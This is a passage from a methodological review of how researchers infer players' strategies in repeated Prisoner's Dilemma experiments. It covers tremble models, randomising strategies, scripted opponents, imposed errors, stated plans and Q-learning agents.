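Even twenty strategies may not cover what people do. In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) had students at Purdue University build their own strategies out of "if this, then that" rules. A rule could set the action to take after any sequence of past rounds, and the longest rule that fitted the history applied. The supergames were long (δ = 0.95), and the payoffs were those of the 2011 experiment with R = 32. After practice, the subjects' rules played for them automatically. The analysis covers the 82 subjects who passed a quiz on how the rules worked.

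About three-quarters of decisions came from rules that depended on at most the previous round. Yet 74 of the 82 subjects had at least one rule that depended on the previous three rounds or more. At some point, 40 subjects had a rule to defect after two or more consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. No strategy on the 2012 list responds to a run of mutual cooperation by defecting. Romero and Rosokha suggest that subjects used such rules to find out whether they could exploit a partner, which is more useful to know when many rounds remain.

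These rules rarely applied but had a large effect, since a single defection makes a GRIM player defect in every later round. When the researchers simulated matches between the subjects' strategies, the cooperation rate fell from 69% in the first four rounds of a supergame to 54% in the last four. After they deleted every rule that depended on more than the previous round, the rate fell only from 69% to 66%.

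They then tested whether the standard estimation would detect the pattern. They simulated 82 players who followed eight familiar strategies with a 5% chance of a mistake, and gave a growing fraction of them a rule to defect after three rounds of mutual cooperation. As that fraction rose from none to all, overall cooperation fell from 51% to 35%, but the estimated share of TFT stayed at 30% and no other share moved by more than about two percentage points. The estimated chance of a mistake rose from 5% to 9%, because the estimation counted deliberate defections as mistakes.

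An analyst can look for such habits by checking when the mismatches occur. Real trembles should be about equally common in every round and after every kind of history. If the mismatches cluster after long runs of mutual cooperation, the list is probably missing a rule.

### Clustering without a list

Another approach is to group players by their behaviour and name the groups afterwards. Heller and Tubul did this in 2023, as Backhaus and Breitmoser describe. The analyst calculates how often each player cooperated in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An algorithm such as k-means then sorts players with similar rates into clusters. Heller and Tubul found five clusters, in which players either always defected or followed a pattern closer to randomising than to any deterministic strategy.

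This method needs no candidate strategies, but it needs an assumption about memory because the rates cover only the previous round. It also treats each player's rates as exact, although a player may have faced some outcomes only a few times. Backhaus and Breitmoser show the problem with a simulation in which 100 people each toss a fair coin four times. By chance, about 12 will get four heads or four tails. Clustering found at least three types of coin in every run: one that lands heads half the time and two that do so about 15% and 85% of the time. A mixture model, which accounts for the small number of tosses per person, correctly found one type. The extra clusters matter most for outcomes in which only one player defected, because these are relatively rare.

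Romero and Rosokha could avoid this problem because they had their subjects' complete strategies. They ran each strategy against 100 random sequences of actions and grouped strategies that responded similarly. About 60% of the strategies did not exactly match any of the twenty on the 2012 list, but about 75% fell into clusters centred on TFT, GRIM, ALLD or D-TFT. The share of TFT was 30% by clustering and 33% by standard estimation, while the share of GRIM was 21% and 12%. The two methods gave closer results for the combined share of TFT, GRIM and 2TFT, which all cooperate first and punish the first defection, than for GRIM alone, with 60% by clustering and 55% by estimation.

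### One tremble or many

The basic model assumes the same tremble probability, ε, for all players, so it overstates how strongly a careless player's choices favor one strategy over another. At ε = 0.06, each extra choice that a strategy matches makes that strategy 0.94/0.06, or 15.7, times as likely. For a player who makes mistakes a quarter of the time, the right factor is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

The player-specific trembles that Bland introduced address this problem. A natural way to model them is to replace the single ε with a distribution g_k(ε) for the players who follow strategy k, and to average the likelihood over it:

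L_ik = ∫ (1 − ε)^(f_ik) × ε^(n_i − f_ik) × g_k(ε) dε

A player with many mismatches can now have a high tremble without raising everyone else's.

Subject 6 from the 2011 experiment, who cooperated in 12 of 25 actions, shows how much this can change. With a common tremble of 6% and equal shares for the six strategies, the probability that this subject followed ALLD was 93%. If the subject instead has a personal tremble of 48%, equal to the mismatch rate under ALLD, the probability falls to 20%. This lower figure describes the record much better, and it is barely above the one in six that ALLD would get with no data.

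In the version of the model that Bland selected, the distribution of trembles also varies by strategy. This seems plausible, since always defecting takes less attention than keeping track of a partner's last few actions. But a high tremble for one strategy may also mean that the players classified as using it are using a different strategy.

### Players who randomise

In all of these models, a departure from a deterministic rule counts as a mistake. The rival view is that many players have no deterministic rule and are just more likely to cooperate after some outcomes than after others. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, proposed such a strategy, called semi-grim, which cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection and randomises otherwise. In the version published in 2015, he re-analysed four experiments and estimated the probability of cooperating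 at roughly 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after only one player cooperated, whichever player it was, and 0.1 after mutual defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser later checked these estimates against 12 experiments with more than 1,900 subjects and almost 145,000 decisions. The last row of the table gives the average cooperation rates in the second half of those sessions, when subjects had gained experience.

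| Probability of cooperating | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-grim | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| TFT with a 6% tremble | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GRIM with a 6% tremble | 0.94, if nobody defected earlier | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average in 12 experiments | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

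The two middle columns show why the paper is titled *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*. A TFT player defects after its partner exploits it and cooperates after it exploits its partner, whereas a semi-grim player is equally likely to cooperate in either case.

Semi-grim also has a theoretical motivation. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo had proposed a threshold for δ above which experimental subjects start to cooperate reliably. In the notation used here, it is:

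δ* = (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

Breitmoser (2012), in the first version of *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that a semi-grim equilibrium exists under exactly this condition. Subjects in the 2011 experiment rarely cooperated when R was 32 and δ was 0.75, although the threat of permanent retaliation can support cooperation at those payoffs once δ reaches 0.72. The threshold δ* may explain why. It is 0.82 for those payoffs, so reliable cooperation should not be expected at 0.75.

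An analyst who includes semi-grim on a candidate list needs to count cooperation and defection separately after each type of outcome, instead of only counting how many choices match the strategy. If a player cooperated c_s times and defected d_s times after outcome s, and the strategy cooperates after s with probability p_s, the likelihood is the product of p_s^(c_s) × (1 − p_s)^(d_s) over all outcomes. The first round counts as its own outcome.

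### Telling a randomiser from a mixture

Average cooperation rates cannot show whether individuals randomise. Suppose that 30% of players follow ALLC, 70% follow TFT, and both types tremble 6% of the time. Right after a round in which only the opponent defected, the ALLC players cooperate 94% of the time and the TFT players 6%. If both types are in this position equally often, the average is 32%. The average would be the same if every player cooperated with probability 0.32 there.

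There is also an intermediate case. In game theory, a player with a mixed strategy chooses a deterministic rule at random before each supergame and keeps to it until the end. A player with a behaviour strategy, such as semi-grim, randomises afresh in every round. The three possibilities make different predictions about how often a player will respond in the same way on two occasions when only the opponent has defected:

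| | Two occasions in one supergame | Two occasions in different supergames |
|---|---|---|
| Each player keeps one rule, ALLC or TFT | 89% | 89% |
| Each player draws ALLC or TFT anew for each supergame | 89% | 56% |
| Each player cooperates with probability 0.32 every time | 56% | 56% |

The useful evidence is therefore whether each player acts consistently in the same position. Backhaus and Breitmoser tested whether subjects who had been in a given position at least five times cooperated there at a rate different from 50%. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, about 90% of experienced subjects passed this test, as people who follow firm rules should. When only the opponent had defected, 24% passed in the first half of sessions and 31% in the second.

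Some subjects would fail even if everyone followed a firm rule. A subject with exactly five observations passes only by responding the same way all five times. A TFT player with a 6% tremble would pass 73% of the time, and a player who cooperates with probability 0.3 would pass 17% of the time. The observed pass rates are much closer to 17%, which is hard to explain if most players follow TFT, GRIM or ALLC with occasional mistakes.

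Backhaus and Breitmoser's model comparison also favours behaviour strategies over deterministic ones. They deliberately gave deterministic strategies an advantage by choosing the best of 27 models separately for each of 32 treatments. The models differed in which strategies they included, whether first-round behaviour could vary freely, and whether players could switch strategies between supergames. This meant selecting from about 10^46 combinations, with no penalty for the search. They compared the selected combination with a single model in which some players always defect and the rest follow one of two behaviour strategies. The single model still did better, by about 720 points of ICL-BIC in the first half of sessions and 1,660 in the second.

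The advantage did not hold in all 12 experiments. In the data from Blonski and colleagues, the deterministic models fitted significantly better in both halves of sessions. When the researchers fixed the semi-grim probabilities at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the advantage in the second half of sessions was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports some form of randomising more strongly than it supports those particular probabilities.

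Their preferred model has three types. Defectors nearly always defect. Strong and cautious cooperators both follow semi-grim after the first round. In round 1, the strong ones usually cooperate with a probability above 0.9 and the cautious ones with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. As δ rises relative to δ*, cautious cooperators replace defectors and strong cooperators replace cautious ones. The journal version, *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2026), keeps these types and concludes that the game's parameters mainly change how common each type is, not how cooperators behave after the first round.

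### Objections to semi-grim

A deterministic rule with a longer memory can look random to an analyst who considers only the last round. A TF2T player cooperates after a partner's first defection and defects after the second, so they would fail the consistency test without randomising. Backhaus and Breitmoser checked for this by letting strategies depend on two rounds. This improved the fit slightly, but not enough to justify the extra parameters. However, their data come from games without noise, and longer memories seem to be much more common in games with noise.

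The method may also count players as semi-grim when their real strategy is missing from the list. Semi-grim allows for both actions after every outcome, so it never fits anyone very badly. In a 2023 paper, Romero and Rosokha simulated populations with no semi-grim players, and the method still gave semi-grim a positive share. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that this happened because many of the simulated players followed unlisted strategies. In their own simulations, with 50 players and 20 actions each after the first round, the method mistook deterministic players for semi-grim ones less than 2% of the time. But those players followed only listed strategies, so the simulations do not show what happens when the list is incomplete, as it usually is with real players.

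The assumed tremble also affects the result. When Backhaus and Breitmoser assigned each subject to the best-fitting strategy, semi-grim was the best fit for 61% of subjects with a tremble of 1% and for 52% with a tremble of 3%. A low tremble makes every mismatch count heavily against a deterministic strategy, so part of semi-grim's apparent popularity comes from assuming a low tremble.

Defenders of deterministic strategies can also argue that people change rules between supergames. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in their survey that, if players may switch, five deterministic strategies (ALLD, GRIM, TFT, ALLC and D-TFT) exactly account for 84% of choices in supergames that last more than one round. But short supergames are easy to fit. In a two-round supergame, every possible record matches at least one of the five strategies, except defection after mutual cooperation and cooperation after mutual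 defection, which are both rare. Of the three switching models Backhaus and Breitmoser compared, the one in which players draw a new strategy at random for each supergame fitted worst. When Romero and Rosokha let subjects build strategies that could include probabilities, many chose to randomise, which is direct evidence for some randomising.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour. If a TFT player hesitates after being exploited, and so trembles 30% of the time in that situation but rarely elsewhere, we can also say that the player randomises there with probability 0.3. The standard model doesn't allow for this difference because it assumes the same tremble rate after every outcome. Backhaus and Breitmoser claim only that randomising is the best description available to an outside observer, not that people mentally toss a coin. An analyst can avoid choosing a label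 by adding a strategy whose probability of cooperating after each outcome is estimated from the data. If the estimated probabilities are close to 0 and 1, a deterministic rule is enough. If the probability is near 0.3 after one-sided defections, no single tremble rate will describe those players well.

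## Producing histories that tell strategies apart

An analyst can learn little about a player's strategy from steady cooperation, so the records need to include defections. An experimenter can wait for defections, program an opponent to defect, or have the computer change players' moves. These methods differ in how much they reveal and how much they alter the behaviour under study.

### Observational equivalence

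Two strategies are observationally equivalent on a record of play if they prescribe the same action in every round. ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2 all cooperate until someone defects, so they are equivalent on any record without a defection. After n rounds of unbroken cooperation, the record has the same likelihood, (1 − ε)^n, under each of them, so more such rounds would not help to estimate how their combined share divides among them.

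In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) asked subjects to build simple models that fitted records of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, subjects tended to guess one that punishes. An analyst who describes a steadily cooperative player as playing tit-for-tat makes the same guess.

### Six strategies in six rounds

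A scripted opponent, which follows a program the experimenter has fixed, can separate all six strategies in one short supergame. Suppose it plays C, D, C, C, D in the first five rounds. Its action in round 6 doesn't matter, because the player chooses its own round 6 action without seeing it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | D | |
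| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| T2 | C | C | D | D | C | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | D | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The opponent's second defection separates GRIM from WSLS. If the opponent had defected once and then cooperated for a hundred rounds, both strategies would have kept defecting. Their moves differ only after a round of mutual defection, when WSLS returns to cooperation while GRIM keeps defecting.

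The timing of the defections matters as much as their number:

| Opponent's first five actions | Strategies that remain identical through round 6 |
|---|---|
| C C C C C | ALLC, TFT, GRIM, T2 and WSLS |
| C C C C D | TFT, GRIM, T2 and WSLS |
| C D C C C | GRIM and WSLS |
| C D D C C | TFT and T2 |
| C D C C D | None |

If the opponent defects twice in a row, TFT retaliates once for each defection, while T2 punishes the first for two rounds and ignores the second. Both therefore defect twice and then cooperate. A history separates them only if the opponent cooperates right after its first defection.

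### What one round is worth

A round is informative if at least two candidate strategies prescribe different actions. When a player's action matches one strategy and not another, it multiplies the likelihood ratio between them by (1 − ε)/ε in favour of the first. At ε = 0.1 this factor is 9, so three such rounds give a ratio of 729 to 1.

For example, a WSLS player who faces the script above acts differently from TFT in rounds 4, 5 and 6, which makes the record 729 times as likely under WSLS as under TFT. If the player follows TFT instead, the record is only 9 times as likely under TFT as under WSLS, because the analyst applies WSLS to the player's actual history. Once the TFT player has cooperated in round 4, WSLS also prescribes cooperation in round 5 and defection in round 6, so only round 4 separates the two.

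An experimenter therefore cannot plan a script just by comparing the rows of the first table. The next table gives the correct counts for a player who makes no mistakes.

| Player's strategy | Rounds that count against ALLC | Against TFT | Against GRIM | Against T2 | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | – | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| TFT | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GRIM | 4 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| T2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
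| WSLS | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

Each row except the first contains a 1, so a single tremble in the wrong round could lead to the wrong answer. Suppose each informative round separates the same two strategies, and the analyst picks the one with the higher likelihood:

| Informative rounds | Ratio if the player never trembles, ε = 0.1 | Chance of picking the wrong strategy | Ratio if the player never trembles, ε = 0.25 | Chance of picking the wrong strategy |
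|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 729 | 2.8% | 27 | 16% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 0.9% | 243 | 10% |

### Planning the number and placement of defections

The experimenter can simulate each candidate strategy against the script, find the pair of strategies with the fewest informative rounds, and repeat the supergame until that pair has enough. With ε = 0.1 and a target of five informative rounds, the script above has to run five times. Repeating the supergame is better than lengthening it, because a GRIM player that has started to punish defects until the end, and only a new supergame shows again whether it starts by cooperating.

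Random endings increase the number of supergames needed. With δ = 0.8, only a third of supergames reach round 6, so it takes about 15 on average to observe five reactions to the second defection. The experimenter can save a round by dropping the opening cooperation. The resulting script, D, C, C, D, is the shortest that separates all six strategies. It takes five rounds and lowers the average to about 12 supergames. But the opponent then defects before any cooperation has taken place, and a player may treat that differently from a betrayal.

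Telling more candidate strategies apart requires a longer script. TF2T retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it cooperates in every round against C, D, C, C, D, just as ALLC does. If the opponent defects again in round 6, TF2T defects in round 7, while ALLC still cooperates.

### Waiting for cooperation to break down

The least intrusive option is to let players face one another and use whatever defections occur. The partners are real and behave as they normally would, but informative rounds may be very rare. In games with chat between people and GPT-5.2, Anwar and Georgalos found that fewer than one round in six followed a defection.

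When partners intend to cooperate, the analyst has to wait for their mistakes to see how a player reacts to defection. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers an observer watching a population in which everyone follows the same strategy, which depends only on the previous round, and errs with small probability ε. The observer can readily work out the best response to that strategy only if the number of observations is much larger than 1/ε. If a partner errs in 2% of rounds, five mistakes take about 250 rounds, or 50 supergames at δ = 0.8. Some of those mistakes will fall in the last round of a supergame, when the player cannot react.

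How much an analyst can learn from a mistake depends on the players' strategies. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that WSLS can correct a mistaken defection, while TFT and GRIM cannot. Two WSLS players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, so the analyst sees only a very short episode. Two TFT players take turns retaliating until another mistake occurs, and in the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes.

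Natural defections are also spread unevenly across players. A player who often defects will meet retaliation and produce many informative rounds, while one who cooperates with other cooperators may produce none. The estimates are therefore most precise for frequent defectors, whose cooperation is least in question.

### Scripted and random opponents

A fixed script gives every player the same opportunities to react, but its moves don't depend on what the player does, so cooperating can't bring about more cooperation later. With R = 40 and the other payoffs from the 2011 experiment, a player who always cooperates earns 144 points over the five scripted moves, and one who always defects earns 200. A self-interested player who realises this should switch to ALLD. The analyst would then correctly estimate how the player treats a machine it can't influence, which is probably not what the analyst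 wanted to measure.

Players may also behave differently because the opponent seems odd. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that some early experiments found unusually little cooperation, and that Dal Bó later listed several flaws in them, including that subjects played against an experimenter instead of each other. An experimenter can make a script less noticeable by varying when the defections come and by using it in only some supergames. The experimenter can also use an opponent that follows TFT except for one or two planned defections. Players then benefit from cooperating, but they no longer all face the same history.

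A random opponent, such as one that tosses a coin every round, needs no planning and eventually produces every pattern, including ones that would expose a strategy missing from the candidate list. But it does this slowly. For example, the sequence D, C, C, D comes up in only about one in every 16 sets of four rounds. A coin-tossing opponent also gives a player even less reason to cooperate. With R = 40, cooperating earns an average of 26 points a round, while defecting earns 37.5.

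Changing the opponent's actions also leaves some parts of a strategy untested. TFT and GRIM can each be written as a table with ten entries, two for the actions in the two states and eight for the moves between states. *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016), which tried to recover such tables from simulated play, treats only six of the ten as identifiable. The other four cover rounds in which the player departed from its own strategy, so a player who never does so gives no evidence about them, whatever the opponent does. For example, a scripted opponent cannot show whether a GRIM player would also start defecting permanently after its own accidental defection.

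Researchers have more freedom with software. They have forced agents trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to deviate once, and they can put an invented history into a language model's prompt.

### Imposed errors

The random reversals in the 2012 experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues created accidental defections, but each player still had a real partner who responded. If two players always intend to cooperate, the chance of at least one accidental defection in eight rounds is 88% at an error rate of 1/8 and 64% at a rate of 1/16.

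Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. The error rate was 1/8 at all four benefit levels, and control treatments at the highest level used rates of 1/16 and zero. The instructions called the two actions A and B and fully explained the errors. The analysis used only the last four supergames of each session to limit the effect of learning.

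The computer recorded both the moves subjects intended and the moves it carried out, and the researchers estimated strategies from the intended moves. This makes the estimates much more precise. Suppose a player trembles 6% of the time and the computer then reverses one move in eight. The moves carried out would depart from the player's strategy 17% of the time, so an informative round would multiply the likelihood ratio by about 5, compared with 15.7 for intended moves.

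When the benefit was 3 units, ALLD was the only equilibrium and the most common strategy, with a share of 29%. Strategies that tolerate a first defection, including ALLC, had a combined share of 18%. With higher benefits, cooperation could be an equilibrium, and their combined share rose to 60–63%. No strategy exceeded 30% in any of the four treatments.

WSLS had an estimated share of zero in all four conditions, even with a benefit of 8, where it is an equilibrium. This result is more convincing than a zero from a game without errors would be, because the errors gave subjects many chances to cooperate after mutual defection, the behavior that distinguishes WSLS.

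To check whether tolerant subjects were following TFT but forgiving at random, the researchers also added nine versions of TFT that forgive a defection with probabilities from 10% to 90%. These versions made up 10–19% of the total in the three treatments with cooperative equilibria, compared with 43–57% for lenient strategies that look back more than one round. A 2016 replication project by Camerer and colleagues recorded a successful replication of the experiment.

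### When noise changes the strategy

The control treatments show the main cost of imposing errors. All the figures below are for a benefit of 8 units.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| Tolerate a first defection but punish later ones (TF2T, TF3T, 2TF2T, GRIM2, GRIM3) | 16% | 83% | 57% |
| Punish the first defection (TFT, 2TFT, GRIM) | 44% | 7% | 14% |
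| Defect in round 1 (ALLD, D-TFT) | 16% | 10% | 23% |
| Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Overall cooperation | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Some players who looked like unconditional cooperators in the treatment without errors may have been conditional cooperators whose partners never gave them a reason to punish. In that case, adding errors made the estimates more accurate without changing anyone's strategy. The standard error of the 24% estimate for ALLC is 10 percentage points, so sampling error may also explain part of the drop.

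But this cannot explain the whole difference between the columns. The rate of cooperation after a partner's first defection is counted directly, so it doesn't depend on the candidate list, and it rose from 42% to 77% when the researchers introduced errors at a rate of 1/16. In describing how they had played, many subjects said they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection because the computer might have caused it. One subject deliberately defected a few times, "hoping they would appear accidental".

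Noise also changes which strategies are worth following. Without errors, two GRIM2 players are not in equilibrium, because either could defect once and go unpunished. With errors, defecting once becomes risky, since an accidental defection in the next round could end cooperation permanently. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that with a benefit of 8 units, GRIM2 is an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. A player who adopts it in a noisy game may be responding sensibly to the noise, and might play differently in a game without noise.

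Lowering the error rate did not avoid the problem. At an error rate of 1/16, subjects cooperated overall about as often as they did without errors, but they were even more lenient than at 1/8. Their own trembles also rose from about 5% of intended moves without errors to 9% at either error rate. Errors therefore produced more informative rounds, but each of those rounds multiplied the likelihood ratio by about 10 instead of 17.

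To learn how players behave in a game without errors, the experimenter needs a comparison group that plays one, and should check how often players in each group cooperate after a first defection. If the rates differ as much as they did here, the strategy shares estimated with noise describe only the noisy game.

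## Testing the estimates against known strategies

To check the method, researchers need players whose strategies they know from something other than the players' choices. They have read strategies directly out of learning algorithms, simulated players on a computer, and asked people to write down their plans. The estimates usually put about the right number of players into broad groups, such as those who start by cooperating. They are less reliable for the individual strategies within a group.

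### Plans that people wrote down

*Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2019) compares estimated strategies with ones that subjects stated. Subjects first played supergames in the ordinary way. In a second phase they also wrote a plan by answering five questions, one about what to do in round 1 and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They still chose every action themselves, but between supergames they saw what their plan would have done and could revise it. After 20 minutes the computer took over and played the latest plan for about 15 more supergames. Subjects earned money for points, so a careless plan could reduce their pay.

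For each strategy, the table gives the percentage of subjects who stated it, followed by the percentage the researchers estimated from subjects' choices. D-TFT defects in round 1 and then plays tit-for-tat.

| Treatment | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | D-TFT | ALLD | Estimated tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 48, δ = 1/2 | 4 → 6 | 22 → 13 | 42 → 48 | 4 → 6 | 29 → 27 | 4% |
| R = 32, δ = 3/4 | 2 → 0 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 10 | 13 → 28 | 59 → 48 | 6% |
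| R = 48, δ = 3/4 | 9 → 17 | 36 → 13 | 41 → 56 | – | 14 → 15 | 1% |
| R = 32, δ = 9/10 | 2 → 9 | 50 → 50 | 22 → 11 | 7 → 7 | 18 → 23 | 4% |

The estimated combined share of ALLC, TFT and GRIM, which all cooperate first, is always within 4 percentage points of the share subjects stated. In the third treatment both shares are 86%. But within that 86%, subjects stated TFT and GRIM about equally often, while in the estimates GRIM is more than four times as common as TFT. An analyst with only the choices would have concluded that most subjects in this treatment never forgive a defection.

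Subjects in that treatment cooperated in 77% of second-phase rounds, the highest rate in the table, so they rarely had to show how they treated a defector. In the treatment with the next largest errors, subjects cooperated in only 21% of rounds. That makes ALLD and D-TFT hard to tell apart, because they act differently only after the opponent has cooperated, and the estimates give D-TFT about twice its stated share. Recovery was better in the two treatments where subjects cooperated in 53% and 59% of rounds. Four treatments are too few to prove the pattern. In a fifth, with R = 32 and δ = 1/2, subjects cooperated in only 7% of rounds and the errors were still fairly small, although the least common strategy had a stated share of 8% and an estimated share of 0%.

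The estimated share of ALLC deserves particular caution because it is too high in three of the four treatments in the table, by 7 or 8 percentage points in two of them. Some of the excess probably comes from conditional cooperators whose partners rarely defected.

The experiment was in some ways an easy test. Each estimation used a list of three to five strategies, all of which subjects had stated, whereas an analyst normally has to guess the list. Subjects also saw after each supergame where they had departed from their plan, which may have made their play more orderly than usual. Cooperation rates were within about 4 percentage points of those in the 2011 experiment, where nobody wrote a plan, which suggests that asking for one didn't change how much people cooperated. In a comparison that used only the new sessions, however, cooperation was 7 points higher with plans in one treatment,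 a statistically significant difference.

Subjects could not use the five questions to describe a strategy that depends on more than the previous round. In other sessions, subjects could also choose from a menu that included longer-memory strategies such as TF2T, which defects only after two defections in a row. Only about 11 of the 126 subjects in four such treatments ended with a plan that depended on more than the previous round. The restriction therefore probably mattered little in these games, which had no imposed errors.

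### People who write down probabilities

If a player randomises, no deterministic strategy on the list describes their play correctly. The result can then depend on which strategies the list includes. For one treatment of the 2011 experiment, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55% of subjects played TFT, while Breitmoser estimated that 90% played semi-grim, which randomises after rounds in which only one player defected.

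Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people specify their strategies directly. Subjects used on-screen sliders from 0 to 100 to set their chance of cooperating in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round, which allows about 10 billion different strategies. They played 60 supergames with δ = 0.95. They chose actions themselves in the first ten and practised building strategies in the next ten, and after that their strategies played for them. Of 158 participants, 124 passed a quiz on the instructions and took part in the matches.

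Most of the strategies subjects built were mixed, but about 30% of subjects built exactly TFT, GRIM or ALLD, and another 25% built something close to one of the three. Subjects also moved towards these three as the session went on. The most common mixed strategies were softened forms of tit-for-tat. They cooperated after mutual cooperation, defected after mutual defection and randomised after a one-sided defection, with cooperation more likely if the player itself had defected.

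The researchers then ran the standard estimations on the data. When the list contained deterministic strategies, the method classified the mixed versions of TFT, GRIM and ALLD as the pure ones. An estimated TFT share of 40% would therefore mean that TFT is the nearest listed strategy for 40% of players, some of whom may depart from it often and on purpose. With Breitmoser's list, the method estimated that semi-grim was one of the most popular strategies, although no subject had built it.

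For example, suppose a player cooperates in 6 of 10 rounds after defecting alone and in 2 of 10 after only the partner defected. The player clearly responds to who was at fault, as TFT does and semi-grim doesn't. But the player also departs from TFT in six of the 20 rounds, four times by defecting and twice by cooperating, which is very unlikely with a 6% tremble. These 20 rounds are about 46 times as likely under semi-grim with a 30% chance of cooperating in both situations as they are under TFT. The analyst would report that the player doesn't reciprocate, because the only reciprocal strategy on the list allowed too few departures.

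Romero and Rosokha also warn that estimates for flexible mixed strategies can be unreliable, especially if the analyst ignores the first round. The share of people who randomised in this experiment may not be typical, because having to set a probability with a slider may encourage people to randomise. When subjects could write rules with a longer memory, they partly replaced their mixed strategies with deterministic ones based on more past rounds. Some of the randomising in the main treatment may therefore have substituted for rules that the interface did not allow.

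### Algorithms whose strategies can be read

Learning algorithms offer a stricter test, because some of them store their strategy in a form that anyone can inspect. Kasberger and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation. Their simplest agents remember only the previous round, so they distinguish four situations. For each situation an agent stores one number for cooperating and one for defecting, which approximate the long-run payoff of each action. After every round it updates the number for the action it has just taken:

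new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points earned + δ × highest value in the new situation)

The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main runs, sets how much weight the latest round gets. An agent usually takes the action with the higher value but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training goes on. After training, the agent's strategy can be read from the eight numbers. For example, an agent plays tit-for-tat if cooperation has the higher value after mutual cooperation and after the agent alone defected, and defection has the higher value in the other two situations.

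The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each of 12 combinations of R and δ, using the payoffs of the 2011 experiment. Trained agents make no mistakes, so a pair that has learned to cooperate would never produce an informative round. So the researchers had each pair play 50 more rounds and forced one agent to deviate from its strategy in three of them. The first forced deviation came around round 20 on average, and the others usually followed soon after. The researchers then estimated strategies from the other agent's actions, using a list of 25 strategies.

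They describe the differences between the estimates and the value tables as few and minor. However, they count agents that play D-TFT as TFT in the value tables but as "other" in the estimates. The next table counts them as TFT in both. Each cell gives the percentage of agents according to the value tables, followed by the estimate. WShLSh (win-shift-lose-shift) cooperates only after both players have defected.

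| Treatment | ALLC | TFT and D-TFT | WSLS | WShLSh | ALLD | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.90 | 1.7 → 3.2 | 5.3 → 13.6 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0.1 → 0.4 | 67.5 → 79.7 | 24.2 → 1.8 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.90 | 10.6 → 11.9 | 8.1 → 11.2 | 15.3 → 15.6 | 56.2 → 56.2 | 3.3 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 1.2 |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 9.0 → 12.0 | 17.1 → 33.9 | 10.3 → 10.4 | 2.2 → 2.1 | 33.6 → 39.6 | 27.8 → 1.9 |
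| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 7.1 → 10.3 | 6.0 → 10.2 | 9.9 → 10.1 | 64.2 → 64.2 | 3.1 → 3.8 | 9.7 → 1.3 |

In all 12 treatments, the estimated shares of WSLS and WShLSh are within half a percentage point of their shares in the value tables. The last column shows where the method fails. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, more than a quarter of the agents have a value table that fits none of the familiar strategies, and the estimation assigns nearly all of them to familiar ones. As a result, the estimated share of tit-for-tat is twice its actual share.

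Part of the reason is probably that three deviations by the partner don't bring an agent into every situation. An agent that defects after mutual defection and after defecting alone will defect forever once both agents are defecting, whatever its partner is forced to do. Its value table may prescribe cooperation in the other two situations, but the agent never reaches them, so it looks like ALLD. In every treatment, the estimates for ALLD are indeed at least as high as the value tables imply. Similarly, an agent that cooperates only after defecting alone looks like D-TFT until both agents happen to cooperate in the same round.

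This hardly matters for predicting how the agent will treat its current partner, but it would matter if the agent met a new partner under other circumstances or defected by accident. An experimenter who controls the software can fix the problem by also forcing the agent under study to deviate, or by starting it from each of the four outcomes in turn.

### A strategy that nobody had listed

Win-shift-lose-shift was not among the twenty strategies that Fudenberg and colleagues had compiled for human players. Kasberger and colleagues described it in 2023 as previously undocumented, and they could add it to the candidate list because they had found it in the value tables. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each cooperates half the time.

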